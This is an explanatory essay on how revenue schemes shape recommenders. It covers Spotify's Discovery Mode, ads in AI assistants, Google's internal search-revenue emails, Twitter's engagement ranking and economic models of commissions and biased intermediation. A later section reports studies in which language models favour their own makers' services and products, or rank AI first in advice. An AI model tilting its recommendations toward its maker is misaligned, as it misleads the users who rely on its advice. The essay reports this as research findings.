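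Suppose a song earns $1,000 a month from Radio, Autoplay and Mixes. With Discovery Mode on, the same plays earn $700, so the song needs about 43% more plays to earn $1,000 again. Discovery Mode is therefore most attractive for a song that people go on to save and play again on their own, at the full royalty. This is close to Nelson's argument about tuna. Spotify also counts it against a song, including one in Discovery Mode, when listeners don't engage with it.

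Coase's argument fits Spotify less well. In his account a price helps because those who value the airtime most can outbid the others, but Spotify charges every song the same 30%. That rate can only separate labels that think the deal is worthwhile from those that don't. If every label takes the deal, the songs end up in roughly the order they would have had anyway, so listeners hear much the same music and musicians receive lower royalties. The House Judiciary Committee (2021) raised this worry in a letter to Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, warning of a "race to the bottom".

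Spotify's published evidence covers the benefits to artists. Its statistical modelling shows that artists get an average of 50% more saves, 44% more additions to users' playlists and 37% more followers in the first month. These figures don't show whether listeners benefit, because almost any song that more people hear will get more saves. The useful comparison is with whatever Spotify would have played instead.

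The legal dispute has not settled the question either. In *Genevieve Capolongo v. Spotify* (2025), filed in November 2025, a subscriber called Discovery Mode a modern form of pay-for-play. She said that Spotify kept recommending major-label songs, including ones by Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber, although she had long preferred music outside the mainstream. This is weak evidence of payment, since an algorithm with no commercial signal could easily push famous artists too. Spotify called the suit "nonsense", Rolling Stone reported, and said that the feature doesn't buy plays or affect its editorial playlists, and that the company discloses it in the app and on its website.

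On 30 April 2026, Judge John Koeltl in New York sent the case to private arbitration and dismissed the class claims for good, because Capolongo had accepted terms of use that required both. She had asked for only about $5 to $21 for herself, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*. The judge did not decide whether Discovery Mode is lawful, as The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* stresses. A law firm then signed up Spotify users for claims over the feature through a page titled *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), but has since stopped taking new clients.

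A state investigation may get further. On 22 April 2026 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced demands for information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, to find out whether they took undisclosed payments to promote music. The law firm Benesch explains in *Texas Attorney General Targets Music Streaming "Payola"* (2026) that the investigation appears to rest on a consumer protection law under which the state generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, or that users relied on what it told them. Because the legal question is whether payments were hidden, the outcome wouldn't necessarily show whether they led to better or worse recommendations.

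### Ads that pay for the service

People who think advertising makes recommendations worse may still prefer a slightly worse recommender to none. Running an AI assistant is expensive, and many users will not pay for one. When OpenAI brought ads to ChatGPT, free users could avoid them by paying for a subscription or accepting fewer messages a day. By the end of August 2026, the company reported that its ads were bringing in $1 billion a year.

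Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, modelled the choice such a company faces. A single platform with no competitors offers a menu of plans, each with its own quality, amount of advertising and subscription price. Consumers differ in how much they value quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pick the plan that suits them best. A consumer with value v gets

v × q × (1 − d × a) − price

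where q is the quality the platform supplies, a is the amount of advertising from 0 to 1, and d is the share of quality that full advertising destroys. That loss covers sponsored advice that suits the user less well, distrust of the answers, and users who hold back details because they worry about privacy. Better quality costs more to produce, but it also raises the platform's income from ads, since an assistant that understands a request better can match ads to it better. Ji and colleagues assume this link from what Google and Microsoft have said about their ads, and have no direct measurement of it.

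With subscriptions alone, the platform offers nothing useful to the half of consumers who value quality least. It could make some money from a cheap plan for them, but richer customers would switch down to it. Ads make a cheap plan more worthwhile for the platform, because each improvement to the plan also brings in ad money.

The table works through one of their examples, in which full advertising destroys 60% of the quality.

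| Value placed on quality | Share of consumers | With subscriptions only | With ads allowed | Effect on the consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25% | Nothing useful | Nothing useful | None |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 25% | Nothing useful | Useful service, full ads | Better off |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 17% | Useful service | Higher quality, full ads | Better off |
| 0.67 to 0.85 | 18% | Useful service | Lower quality, some ads | Worse off |
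| Above 0.85 | 15% | Best service | Same service, no ads, higher price | Worse off |

A quarter of consumers get useful service that they wouldn't otherwise have had, although the plans with full ads are not necessarily free. People who never see an ad still lose, because ads make the cheaper plans less appealing and the platform can therefore charge them more before they would switch. In this example, the consumer who values quality most pays about 5% more for the same service.

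Consumers as a group gain about a sixth less than they would from a subscription-only platform. The platform gains more than they lose, so the combined total rises, and Ji and colleagues show that this holds throughout the range of cases they study. But they measure consumers' gains by willingness to pay, which depends on income as well as need. Someone who cares most about people who can't afford a subscription may reasonably put more weight on the second row of the table than on the last.

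A moderate limit on ads can help consumers more than a complete ban. In another example, full advertising destroys 90% of quality, and quality adds more to ad income. Consumers gain 0.032 in total with no limit, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. The cap helps consumers most because it removes some of the damage and leaves enough ad money to pay for better cheap plans. Those better plans also force the platform to charge its top customers less.

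Limiting ads can backfire when ad revenue is what keeps some people in service. Ji and colleagues show that if some consumers get nothing useful even with unlimited ads, as in the table, then tightening the limit slightly from the maximum makes consumers worse off in total. The platform earns less from each improvement to a cheap plan, so it cuts the plan's quality, and people who were barely being served lose service. A complete ban in the same example would raise consumers' total benefit above its level with unlimited ads, but the people in the second and third rows would be worse off.

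Whatever numbers are used, the funding argument justifies selling ads but not recommendations. A company could keep labelled ads in their own space and leave the answers alone, as OpenAI says it does. Even separate ads may do some damage. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization once ads arrived. But that is no reason to do more damage by letting payment influence the answers.

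Ji and colleagues compare ads with a subscription business that keeps running. If subscriptions couldn't cover the fixed cost of the data centres, the alternative to ads might be no service for anyone, and their figures would understate the case for ads.

In the model, however, cheaper computing leads the platform to improve its plans and drop ads from more of them, and no consumer ends up worse off. People on plans with full advertising also get a better assistant, but they see as many ads as before.

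## The view that every revenue scheme shapes what is recommended

A third view of paid recommendations holds that every revenue scheme affects what is recommended, because recommendations follow whatever rewards the system and the people who build it. On this view, a company that drops ads still has to earn money, so its recommendations come under a different pressure. In Ji and colleagues' model of an AI platform, by contrast, only advertising can make an answer worse, so a plan without ads delivers its full quality.

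If this view is right, critics can't treat an ad-free recommender as the honest standard, and companies can't clear themselves by showing that no payment enters the ranking formula.

### What the principle predicts

Stated loosely, the claim that every revenue scheme shapes what is recommended explains nothing, because no recommendation could count against it. If a video site that sells ads recommends three-hour videos, a proponent can say that the site wants more time to show ads. If it recommends short videos, the proponent can say that it wants satisfied viewers who will come back and see more ads.

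A useful version of this view starts with what is rewarded and uses it to predict the errors. It predicts that where the rewarded measure differs from what is good for the user, recommendations will go wrong in ways that favor the measure. For example, a search engine that earns money on each search should be slow to launch features that save people searches, but quick to launch features that both help people and lead them to search more. Recommendations should also shift if the company changes only the reward.

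The principle doesn't predict how big the error will be. One scheme may harm users a hundred times as much as another, so "everyone has incentives" doesn't justify a bad scheme.

The view also does not account for every bias. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a test in which three AI models recommended skincare products from sets of ten with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product in each set had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented ones. A fair model would recommend each product about 10% of the time, but none of the models ever recommended an invented brand, in English or in Chinese. No brand had paid to be recommended. The models presumably knew the real names from their training text, and a new revenue scheme would not change that.

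*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for advice in several fields repeatedly rank AI first. AI companies benefit when people put their money and careers into AI, so the finding fits the view that revenue shapes recommendations. Training on many enthusiastic articles about AI would explain it equally well. Researchers would need to compare models whose makers gain different amounts from the advice to tell the two explanations apart.

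### How a revenue goal reaches the ranking

Even when λ is zero, money can influence recommendations through the signal that engineers train a system to predict, as with the hotel that had the more striking photograph. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter (now X) ranked tweets in April 2023 by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, or replying, whether in fury or delight.

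The company also has to choose between versions of its system, often with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The choice can depend on which result the company compares. Suppose 1,000 people each look something up and 200 of them make a typing error. With spelling correction, they make 1,000 searches. Without it, the 200 have to search again, which makes 1,200. If each search brings in 5 cents from ads, the version with spelling correction earns $50 and the one without it earns $60, so a company that counted searches or ad income in a week-long test would choose the worse version. The extra income would disappear if a sixth of the searches eventually moved to another search engine, but the test would be over by then.

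A team's targets determine which versions it builds. A team that has promised more searches will spend the year on ideas for increasing them. Nobody on the team needs to think about ads or know how much money they bring in.

### Google's argument over searches

Google executives argued over this kind of target in emails that became public in 2023 as exhibits in the US government's antitrust case about search. One exhibit, Gomes (2023), is an email chain from the first week of February 2019 between Ben Gomes, then head of Google Search, and his colleagues Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur. Finance staff had asked for more daily users on desktop computers in the US and Germany. Thakur refused to promise an exact number because the search team had no way to reach one on demand, and added that Google's founders had good reason to separate search from ads.

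Fox explained the pressure by comparing Google to a widget factory, where revenue is price times quantity. The ads team worked on price and thought the search team was doing too little to raise quantity. Google was also about to adopt a company goal of 2% more commercial searches in 2019.

Thakur saw that this goal could conflict with good service, and compared search to a shopping mall. A mall wants people to return often, but if it makes each visit efficient, they may look at fewer products per visit. A search engine that gets people to an answer faster may also lose searches, at least at first. The mall owner in Hagiu and Jullien's model profits by sending shoppers on a longer route, whereas Thakur wanted the shorter one and was warning colleagues that it could reduce searches. Fox suggested that they needn't count changes that made searching more efficient against the goal. The 2% figure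 was removed from the company goal, but only because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations.

On 5 February the ads team declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over weak search revenue. The announcement, in the exhibit Fisher, listed slow growth in searches as the first of three causes and asked the Search and Chrome teams for urgent analysis. Its senders also wrote that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue. Gomes complained the next morning that search was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate lost searches, but not lost revenue. Goodwin's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was 'too involved with ads'* also quotes Gomes pointing out that Google could easily raise searches in ways that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction.

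That spring the executives faced a real choice of this kind, recorded in the exhibit Dischler (2023). Seven months earlier, a change to Chrome's address bar had made it easier to use but led to fewer searches. The group considered undoing the change. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users. He offered other ways to raise searches, such as testing whether to move search suggestions towards the top of the list that appears as people type in the address bar. In the last email of the chain, Jerry Dischler, who ran ads, replied that searches and revenue were still short for the quarter. He asked whether the group should reconsider, and whether there were other "ranking tweaks" they could launch quickly.

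The list under the address bar is a recommender whose formula doesn't include payments, but executives were planning to reorder it to get more searches. This is the closest the emails come to showing revenue pressure acting on a ranking. But Sabharwal expected the new features to be good for users too, so the emails are not evidence that the list got worse.

Google responded in a statement, which its critic Ed Zitron quotes and disputes in *In Response To Google*. The company said that its ads systems do not affect organic results, and quoted trial testimony. Dischler had testified that the organic team does not use data from the ads team for ranking. Gomes had testified that he never liked searches as a measure of growth, that Google would never turn off spelling correction, and that meeting more of users' needs and increasing use "are not necessarily at odds".

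Zitron replied that the systems may be separate but that the people running ads pushed the search team around. Zitron also suspects that Google's March 2019 ranking update reversed earlier quality improvements, partly because 75% of the sites that gained from it had lost ground in 2018. Google called this "baseless speculation". The same pattern would appear if Google had been correcting its own mistakes.

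Google's answer is about payment in the ranking formula, while the emails are mostly about goals, so both can be accurate. The emails show revenue targets reaching the people who design search, and a good deal of resistance, some of it from the ads side, but they don't show anyone lowering the quality of web results. In October 2018 a finance executive took Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads, to be warning that Google was pushing monetisation too hard, according to an exchange published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). A week later Gomes wrote that growth was right as a goal but had to benefit users first.

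Google ended the code yellow in mid-March, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Goodwin reports that the company then created a measure that counts groups of searches instead of individual searches. If a misspelled search and its correction fall into one group, the team gains nothing by making people search twice. About a year later, Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of Search.

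### Feeds that earn from time

A social media feed that shows an ad after every few posts earns more the longer people scroll. To find out what such a feed shows people, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They left out ads, then asked the participants questions about all the tweets in random order.

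The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the newest-first feed. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the tweets in the newest-first feed varied. By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
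| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking also picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both +0.24), and after reading them people thought worse of their opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Overall, it was barely better than no ranking at showing users what they said they wanted, and for political tweets it was worse. The useful version of the principle predicts this. People mostly engage with what they want to see, so a ranking trained on engagement does a little better overall. But they also engage with angry political tweets they don't want, and the ranking favors those tweets.

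Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so ranking tweets by what people say they want has its own bias, in favour of the reader's side.

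The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed only once. Longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on how people feel about their political opponents. The newest-first feed is also an imperfect baseline, because Twitter's recommendations influence which accounts people follow.

The audit also tests the effect of the training signal, not of the ads. A feed without ads that ranked tweets by predicted replies would probably promote angry tweets too.

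### What subscriptions reward

People may renew a subscription because the recommendations are good, or because opening the app each evening has become a habit, and the renewal figures look the same in both cases.

Renewals are also slow to measure. A company that wants to compare two ranking systems this month can't wait a year to see who cancels, so it has a reason to use a quicker signal, such as hours watched, as an ad-funded feed does. The pressure to increase viewing should still be weaker for a subscription service, because a subscriber who would have renewed anyway adds no income by watching more, while an ad-funded feed earns more from every extra hour.

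*Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) examines whether a subscription service would ever gain from recommending the wrong thing. In its model, a streaming platform offers its own content and one rival's. Users don't know which suits them better, but the platform does. If the platform and its users deal only once, accurate recommendations are the most profitable. The users have already paid, so the platform gains nothing by misdirecting them, and people will pay more in advance for a service they expect to match them well.

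This result depends on how the platform pays for the rival's content. If it pays a royalty for each viewing, it saves money whenever it sends a viewer to its own content instead. Netflix pays fixed fees, which remove that incentive. Spotify still has an incentive to steer listeners, even those who pay a subscription, because it takes a commission on Discovery Mode plays.

When the platform and its users deal with each other a second time, honesty may stop being the most profitable policy, for two reasons. First, if more users come to believe they prefer the platform's own content, the platform could do better without the rival and so can negotiate a lower fee. This incentive always favours the platform's own content. Second, users who believe they prefer the generally stronger content expect to enjoy the service more and will pay more for it, which gives the platform an incentive to favour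 whichever content is better. This second incentive matters more when the platform has more bargaining power.

Suppose the two kinds of content are equally good, so each suits half of the users, and the platform keeps 80% of the gains from its deal with the rival. In Drugov and Jeon's solution, the platform then recommends its own content to two-thirds of users, so a sixth of all users get the worse match. Now suppose the rival's content suits 60% of users and the platform keeps 90% of the gains. The platform then recommends the rival's content to about 65% of users, more than it suits, so a subscription can bias a service against its own products.

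No data support the model, and it assumes a platform with no competitors. But it refutes the claim that a company paid only by its users has no reason to mislead them. It also helps answer the objection that the principle would fit any outcome, because it predicts which way the bias should go under which conditions.

### Recommenders with products of their own

Booking.com's holding company also owns Kayak, which compares hotel prices across booking sites, including the company's own. The holding company's chief executive said in 2013 that the company would not bias Kayak's results. Economists collected Kayak's results for 1,784 hotels between October 2014 and September 2017. When several sites offered the same hotel at the same price, Kayak tended to make offers from Booking.com and its sister sites more visible. Hotels also seemed to rank lower in Kayak's list when Expedia, a rival of Booking.com,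 had the lowest price.

The more visible offer does the user little harm if the price is the same. Ranking hotels lower when they are cheapest on Expedia is worse, because a user may never scroll down to a bargain. Ownership isn't the only possible cause, though. Kayak also earns fees from other booking sites, and it told users that it balanced prices against its own revenue when it ordered the offers, so the affiliated sites may have earned it more per click.

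Drugov and Jeon cite work by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) as an example of Amazon's bias towards its own products, though Reimers and Waldfogel's tests gave less consistent results.

AI models can favour their makers too. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write code for 20 kinds of task that need an outside service, such as storage or translation, and for which several companies offer a suitable one. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to one of these providers, and three did not. The study measured bias as how much more often a model chose its own company's or partner's service than the independent models did. If a Google model chose Google's service 50% of the time and the independent models chose it 35% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

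Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own side, of up to 18.8 points. When models worked as agents building ten-file projects, the gap reached 39.2 points. In the strongest case, after a model picked its own side's service for the first file, it chose that side's services 90.3% of the time in later files where any provider's would have worked. A human programmer might also stay with one provider to keep things simple, so this persistence is not all bias. But it makes the first choice more important, and the user may not notice the model making it.

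In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI models for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models placed their own companies' products an average of 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every five rankings. OpenAI's models promoted themselves most.

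In a different test, reported in *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and the question also named a company as a possible investment. Three Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. Two GPT models did not favour OpenAI, and a Gemini model put the probability about 1.2% higher when the company was Google. A model can therefore favour its maker in one test and not in another, so it isn't safe to assume that models generally favour their makers.

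None of these tests shows that anyone trained a model to sell. A model may favour its maker's services because its training text included more about them. When researchers gave models false identities, the models' preferences shifted to match the company they identified as their maker, which suggests that some of the favouritism depends on that identity. The result may be the same for the user, but the cause matters for the remedy, since a company could drop every revenue target and still have a model that recommends the company's own products.

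### The schemes compared

The table lists what each scheme rewards, the error this makes more likely, and a check a user could try. It includes charging by use, as Anthropic does for some customers.

| Scheme | What it rewards | Error to expect | How a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads beside the results | More searches, more time, more clicks on ads | Slow routes to an answer, and posts that provoke | A familiar task takes more steps than it used to |
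| Paid placement | High bids | Sellers with high margins near the top | The top items fall a long way when the user sorts by price or rating |
| Commission | Sales, especially expensive ones | Costly options, and never "buy nothing" | Good options that pay no commission are missing |
| Subscription | Renewals | Habit-forming suggestions, or a tilt in the choice of content | After a month without the service, the user doesn't miss it |
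| Charge by use | More use | Long answers and unnecessary steps | A request for a short answer loses nothing useful |
| Own products | Sales of those products | The company's product above a better rival | Another company's recommender ranks the product lower |

Most of these checks can also give a false alarm. A task may take more steps because it has become harder, and a second recommender that disagrees with the first may be the one at fault. Comparing recommenders works best when they earn money in different ways. Two comparison sites that take commissions from the same hotels tend to favor those hotels, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is honest.

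## When the seller who pays most is also the best choice: the economic models

Critics and defenders of paid recommendations disagree about whether the seller who pays most is also a good choice for the user. Economists have built models to find out when each side is right. In these models, sellers choose how much to pay, knowing that rivals can pay too and that customers may be suspicious.

### An adviser with two commissions

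*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models a customer choosing between two products, A and B, such as two pension plans or two medical treatments. Only one suits the customer. Neither the customer nor the sellers know which, but an adviser has some private evidence. Let q be the adviser's probability that A is suitable, so B is suitable with probability 1 − q.

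The adviser earns a commission of fA for selling A or fB for selling B, and loses w if the product proves unsuitable. The loss could be a fine, a revoked licence, a damaged reputation, or a doctor's distress at having let a patient down. Recommending A earns the adviser, on average,

fA − (1 − q)w

because A is unsuitable with probability 1 − q. Recommending B earns fB − qw. The adviser therefore prefers A when

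fA − (1 − q)w ≥ fB − qw

Collecting the terms with q gives 2qw ≥ w − (fA − fB), and dividing by 2w gives the cutoff:

q* = 1/2 − (fA − fB)/(2w)

The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least the cutoff q*. If the commissions are equal, the cutoff is 1/2, and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If A pays more, the cutoff falls, and the adviser recommends A to some customers whom B would probably suit better. Once the gap between the commissions reaches w, the adviser recommends A to everyone.

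Say A pays 60, B pays 20 and w is 100. The cutoff is then 1/2 − 40/200 = 0.3. If q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the adviser steers the 20% of customers with q between 0.3 and 0.5 to A, though B is more likely to suit them. For these customers, A has a 40% chance of being suitable on average, compared with 60% for B. Because they are a fifth of all customers, the overall share who get a suitable product falls by 4 points, from 75% to 71%.

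The fall is small because the adviser's recommendations change first where the evidence is weakest. The adviser still recommends B to a customer with q = 0.1. In this example the harm grows with the square of the gap between the commissions, so a gap of 20 would produce a fall of one percentage point and a gap of 80 a fall of 16. The size of the commissions doesn't matter, so the advice would be the same if A paid 1,060 and B paid 1,020.

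### Sellers who bid against each other

In the full model, sellers set their own commissions and then their prices. A seller that raises its commission wins the customers near the cutoff but also pays the higher rate on all its other sales.

If the two sellers have the same costs, they end up paying the same commission, so the adviser recommends the product more likely to suit the customer. This holds even if the adviser cares very little about suitability. Such an adviser is easier to sway, so both sellers pay more, but the increases cancel out. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011), Ottaviani calls this "a race to the top".

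Suppose a suitable product is worth 200 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth 100, and each costs 60 to make. Customers can buy only what the adviser recommends, as with a prescription drug. Each seller pays a commission of 65 if w is 50, and 110 if w is 5. In both cases customers pay 175, the average value of a product that suits them three times in four. The adviser earns a lot from the commissions, and the advice is as good as it would be without them.

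Now let B cost 100 to make, while A still costs 60. A has more to gain from each sale, so it pays a higher commission and the adviser leans towards it. Whether that is good depends on whether production costs count. A customer with q = 0.3 would value A at 130 and B at 170 on average, a difference of 40, which is exactly what A saves in production. For anyone with a higher q, the saving outweighs the poorer match. The cutoff that creates the most total value is therefore

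1/2 − c/(2v) = 0.3

where c is A's cost advantage of 40 and v is 100, the extra value of a suitable product.

This is the same cutoff as in the example with commissions of 60 and 20. There, customers lost an average of 4 in value from the adviser's bias, because four in a hundred lost a match worth 100. But if A is 40 cheaper to make, moving a fifth of customers to A saves an average of 8. The payment therefore increased total value, even though it distorted the advice relative to what an informed customer would choose at equal prices.

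When the sellers set their own commissions, A gets too few customers. With q spread evenly, solving Inderst and Ottaviani's equations gives a cutoff of 1/2 − c/(v + 6w), which is 0.4 when w is 50. A pays 50, B pays 40, and A gets 60% of customers when it ought to get 70%. A, the cheaper seller, holds back because it makes more sales and would pay any increase in commission on all of them. A large shop is slow to cut its prices for the same reason.

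The result counts against the view that commissions can only make advice worse, but it doesn't show that customers benefit. In the model, sellers charge exactly what customers expect the product to be worth, so customers break even on average, with or without commissions. The savings go to the sellers and the adviser. In its summary, Kellogg Insight writes that brokers who respond to such incentives "can benefit consumers", but that would require something the model leaves out, such as price competition that passes some of the savings on.

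### Why disclosure can backfire

If commissions are hidden, A can raise its commission without lowering its price, because customers don't know about the increase. If commissions are disclosed, customers can work out that the adviser now recommends A on weaker evidence. With the cutoff at 0.4, product A has a 70% chance of being suitable when the adviser recommends it, and customers will pay 170 for it. If a higher commission moved the cutoff to 0.3, the chance would drop to 65% and the price to 165. Because disclosure means that a seller who raises its commission must also lower its price, both sellers cut their commissions.

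Disclosure makes the cheaper seller, A, cut its payment by more than B does. A's customers range from those it almost certainly suits to those close to the cutoff, and disclosure makes A care about how much the doubtful ones lower the average value. At a cutoff of 0.4, the average customer sent to A values it at 170 and a customer at the cutoff values it at 140, a difference of 30. For B, which has fewer customers, the figures are 180 and 160, a difference of 20. Disclosure subtracts this difference from what each seller is willing to pay, so A loses more influence.

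With disclosure, the cutoff in the example becomes 1/2 − c/(2v + 6w). The table compares an adviser who loses 50 from a bad recommendation with one who loses 5.

| | w = 50, hidden | w = 50, disclosed | w = 5, hidden | w = 5, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on A | 50 | 24 | 91.5 | 65.9 |
| Commission on B | 40 | 16 | 88.5 | 64.1 |
| Customers sent to A (ideally 70%) | 60% | 58% | 81% | 67% |
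| Average value lost per customer | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.16 | 0.07 |

The careful adviser already recommended the cheaper product too rarely, and disclosure makes that slightly worse, while the careless adviser recommended it too often, which disclosure almost corrects. In this example, disclosure does more harm than good when w is above about 10. All the losses are small compared with prices of 160 to 190.

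Ottaviani told Kellogg Insight that "disclosure is actually good policy" where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter. The example was mortgage brokers seeking a quick profit before the 2008 financial crisis. So the usual argument against disclosure, that it weakens useful competition between sellers, is strongest for the advisers whom customers have the least reason to worry about.

Inderst and Ottaviani find another drawback of disclosure. Advisers with more training give better advice, and customers will pay more for products that come with better advice. When commissions are hidden, competing sellers pass all of that extra money on to the adviser, who therefore has a reason to train. When commissions are disclosed, the sellers keep it, and the adviser loses that reason. Caps on commissions have a drawback too. If a cap is low enough to bind both sellers, they pay the same commission,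 and the adviser ignores the difference in their costs.

### Congruence and conflict

In that model, the products are fixed and only the advice changes. De Cornière and Taylor (2019) examine how a biased recommender changes the products in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*. Their recommender owns one of two competing sellers and sends it some customers who would be better off with the rival. Because it has these extra customers, the favoured seller gains more from raising its earnings per customer, while the rival gains less. The effect on users depends on how a seller raises those earnings.

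In a market with conflict, sellers earn more per customer by offering a worse deal, usually a higher price, while in a market with congruence they earn more by offering a better one. A free website is the usual example of congruence, because advertisers pay more to appear beside better content.

Insurance sold through a price-comparison site is a case of conflict. (The British site Confused.com belonged to the same group as the car insurer Admiral when de Cornière and Taylor wrote.) In this example, customers are spread evenly along a line, with an insurer at each end. A policy is worth less to a customer the further away its insurer is, by up to €30 at the far end. All the customers rely on the site. If the site is honest, each insurer charges €30 above its costs and gets half of the customers.

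Now the site sends its own insurer an extra 30% of customers, all of whom would do better with the rival. That insurer raises its margin to €36, and the rival cuts its margin to €24 to win people back. The site's insurer still ends up with 60% of customers, even though it now charges more. The average customer is €1.50 worse off, with €1.20 coming from a higher price and €0.30 from a worse fit.

Online maps are an example of congruence. Suppose two free map services earn money from ads, and one of them belongs to the search engine people use to find a map. A map of quality 5 earns 10 per user from ads, and each extra point of quality earns 1 more per user. Building a map of quality x costs 0.1 × x², however many people use it. Users differ in which map they like, and using the one that suits them less makes them worse off by up to 10. If the search engine recommends honestly, both maps have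 a quality of 5.

If the search engine sends its own map an extra 10% of users who would be better off with the rival, it can spread the cost of improving that map over more users. Its map's quality rises to 7 and the rival's falls to 3. Four in five users now get the better map. The average user gains 1.2 in quality and loses 0.9 in fit, so the bias leaves users better off overall.

Bias doesn't always help users under congruence. If quality were more expensive, at 0.175 × x², the favoured map would improve only from 2.5 to 3, and the average user would lose slightly more in fit than they gained in quality. De Cornière and Taylor show that bias helps users under congruence only if quality is cheap enough to improve and users' tastes don't differ too much. Under conflict, it always hurts users as a group. The model also assumes that both sellers stay in business, but a rival map that keeps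 losing users might close, leaving the search engine's map with no competitor to beat.

The same market can be of either kind. When sellers choose both price and quality, congruence is more likely if quality is cheap to improve and competition is fierce, because a seller that gains many customers from a small improvement would rather pay once for better quality than give every customer a discount.

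The distinction also changes the effect of disclosure. Suppose the insurance customers learn exactly how biased the site is. Those it sends to its own insurer get a better fit than they would at the rival, worth €12 on average, but they also pay €12 more. This gives them just enough reason to follow the advice. If the site were any more biased, they would do better to buy from the rival. Disclosure therefore limits the bias but doesn't remove it. On the map site, disclosure changes nothing because the favoured map is better and users who know about the bias still want it.

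De Cornière and Taylor find that two other remedies can also hurt users. Making the recommender send each seller half of the customers who rely on it removes the bias but hurts users in both kinds of market, because sellers no longer have to compete for those customers. Forcing the recommender to sell off its affiliated seller helps users under conflict but hurts them under congruence, because there the recommender starts charging for its recommendation and takes part of what the seller would have earned from a better product.

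### Recommending to people the product won't suit

All of these recommenders choose between two sellers. A recommender with one product can still mislead people about whether to buy it, and Peitz and Sobolev explain why that can be profitable.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers and a product that costs 75 to make. The product is worth 90 to each of 700 flexible customers. The other 300 are picky. Half of them would find it worth 110 and the other half 30, and only the firm knows which customers are in which half. The firm can't charge picky and flexible customers different prices for the same product.

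If the firm charges 90 and recommends honestly, it sells to the flexible customers and the 150 picky ones whom the product suits, and makes a profit of 850 × 15 = 12,750. Because the product is worth 110 to those 150, the firm can also recommend it to 50 picky customers it doesn't suit and still charge 90. A picky customer who gets the recommendation then has a three in four chance of a good match, which makes the product worth 90 on average, just enough to buy. Sales rise to 900 and profit to 13,500, but 50 people pay 90 for something worth 30 to them, which is less than it cost to make.

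The picky customers know how often the firm misleads people, and they buy because the recommendation is still right more often than not. Customers would stop listening if the firm inflated its recommendations too much, so their understanding limits the bias but doesn't prevent it. Peitz and Sobolev get the same result when an intermediary makes the recommendations and takes a share of the seller's profit.

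Requiring honest recommendations would work well here, because the firm would keep its price at 90 and the waste would stop. But the rule can backfire if 540 of the 1,000 customers are picky. The firm would then earn more by charging 110 for recommended purchases and selling to flexible customers for 80 through a less convenient website. If the inconvenience is equivalent to losing 10 for each of the 460 flexible customers, it wastes 4,600 in total, more than the 4,050 that inflated recommendations would have wasted.

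### Paying to be seen first

Sellers can also pay to have people look at their product first, without it being recommended. In *Paying for prominence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2011) find that a salesman paid by commission promotes the product with the highest commission and steers uninformed customers towards the more expensive product.

This need not contradict Inderst and Ottaviani, in whose model the seller with the lowest costs pays the most. A seller's margin can be large because its costs are low or, as with the €40 kettle, because its price is high, and a recommender paid by commission has no reason to care which.

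Even if commissions don't bias the advice, customers may pay for them. De Cornière and Taylor describe a model by Teh and Wright (2018) in which sellers offer equal commissions, so the advice is unbiased, but raise their prices to cover the cost.

Being first can also lead a seller to charge less. Armstrong (2017), in *Ordered Consumer Search*, explains that a seller whom customers visit late can charge more because it knows that all the earlier sellers disappointed them, while the first seller has to worry that they will look elsewhere. But Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, in *Prominence and consumer search*, find that if sellers don't differ in quality, making one of them prominent typically raises the industry's profits and leaves customers worse off, even though the prominent seller charges less. If sellers do differ in quality, the best one has the most to gain from being first, and customers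 are also better off when it is.

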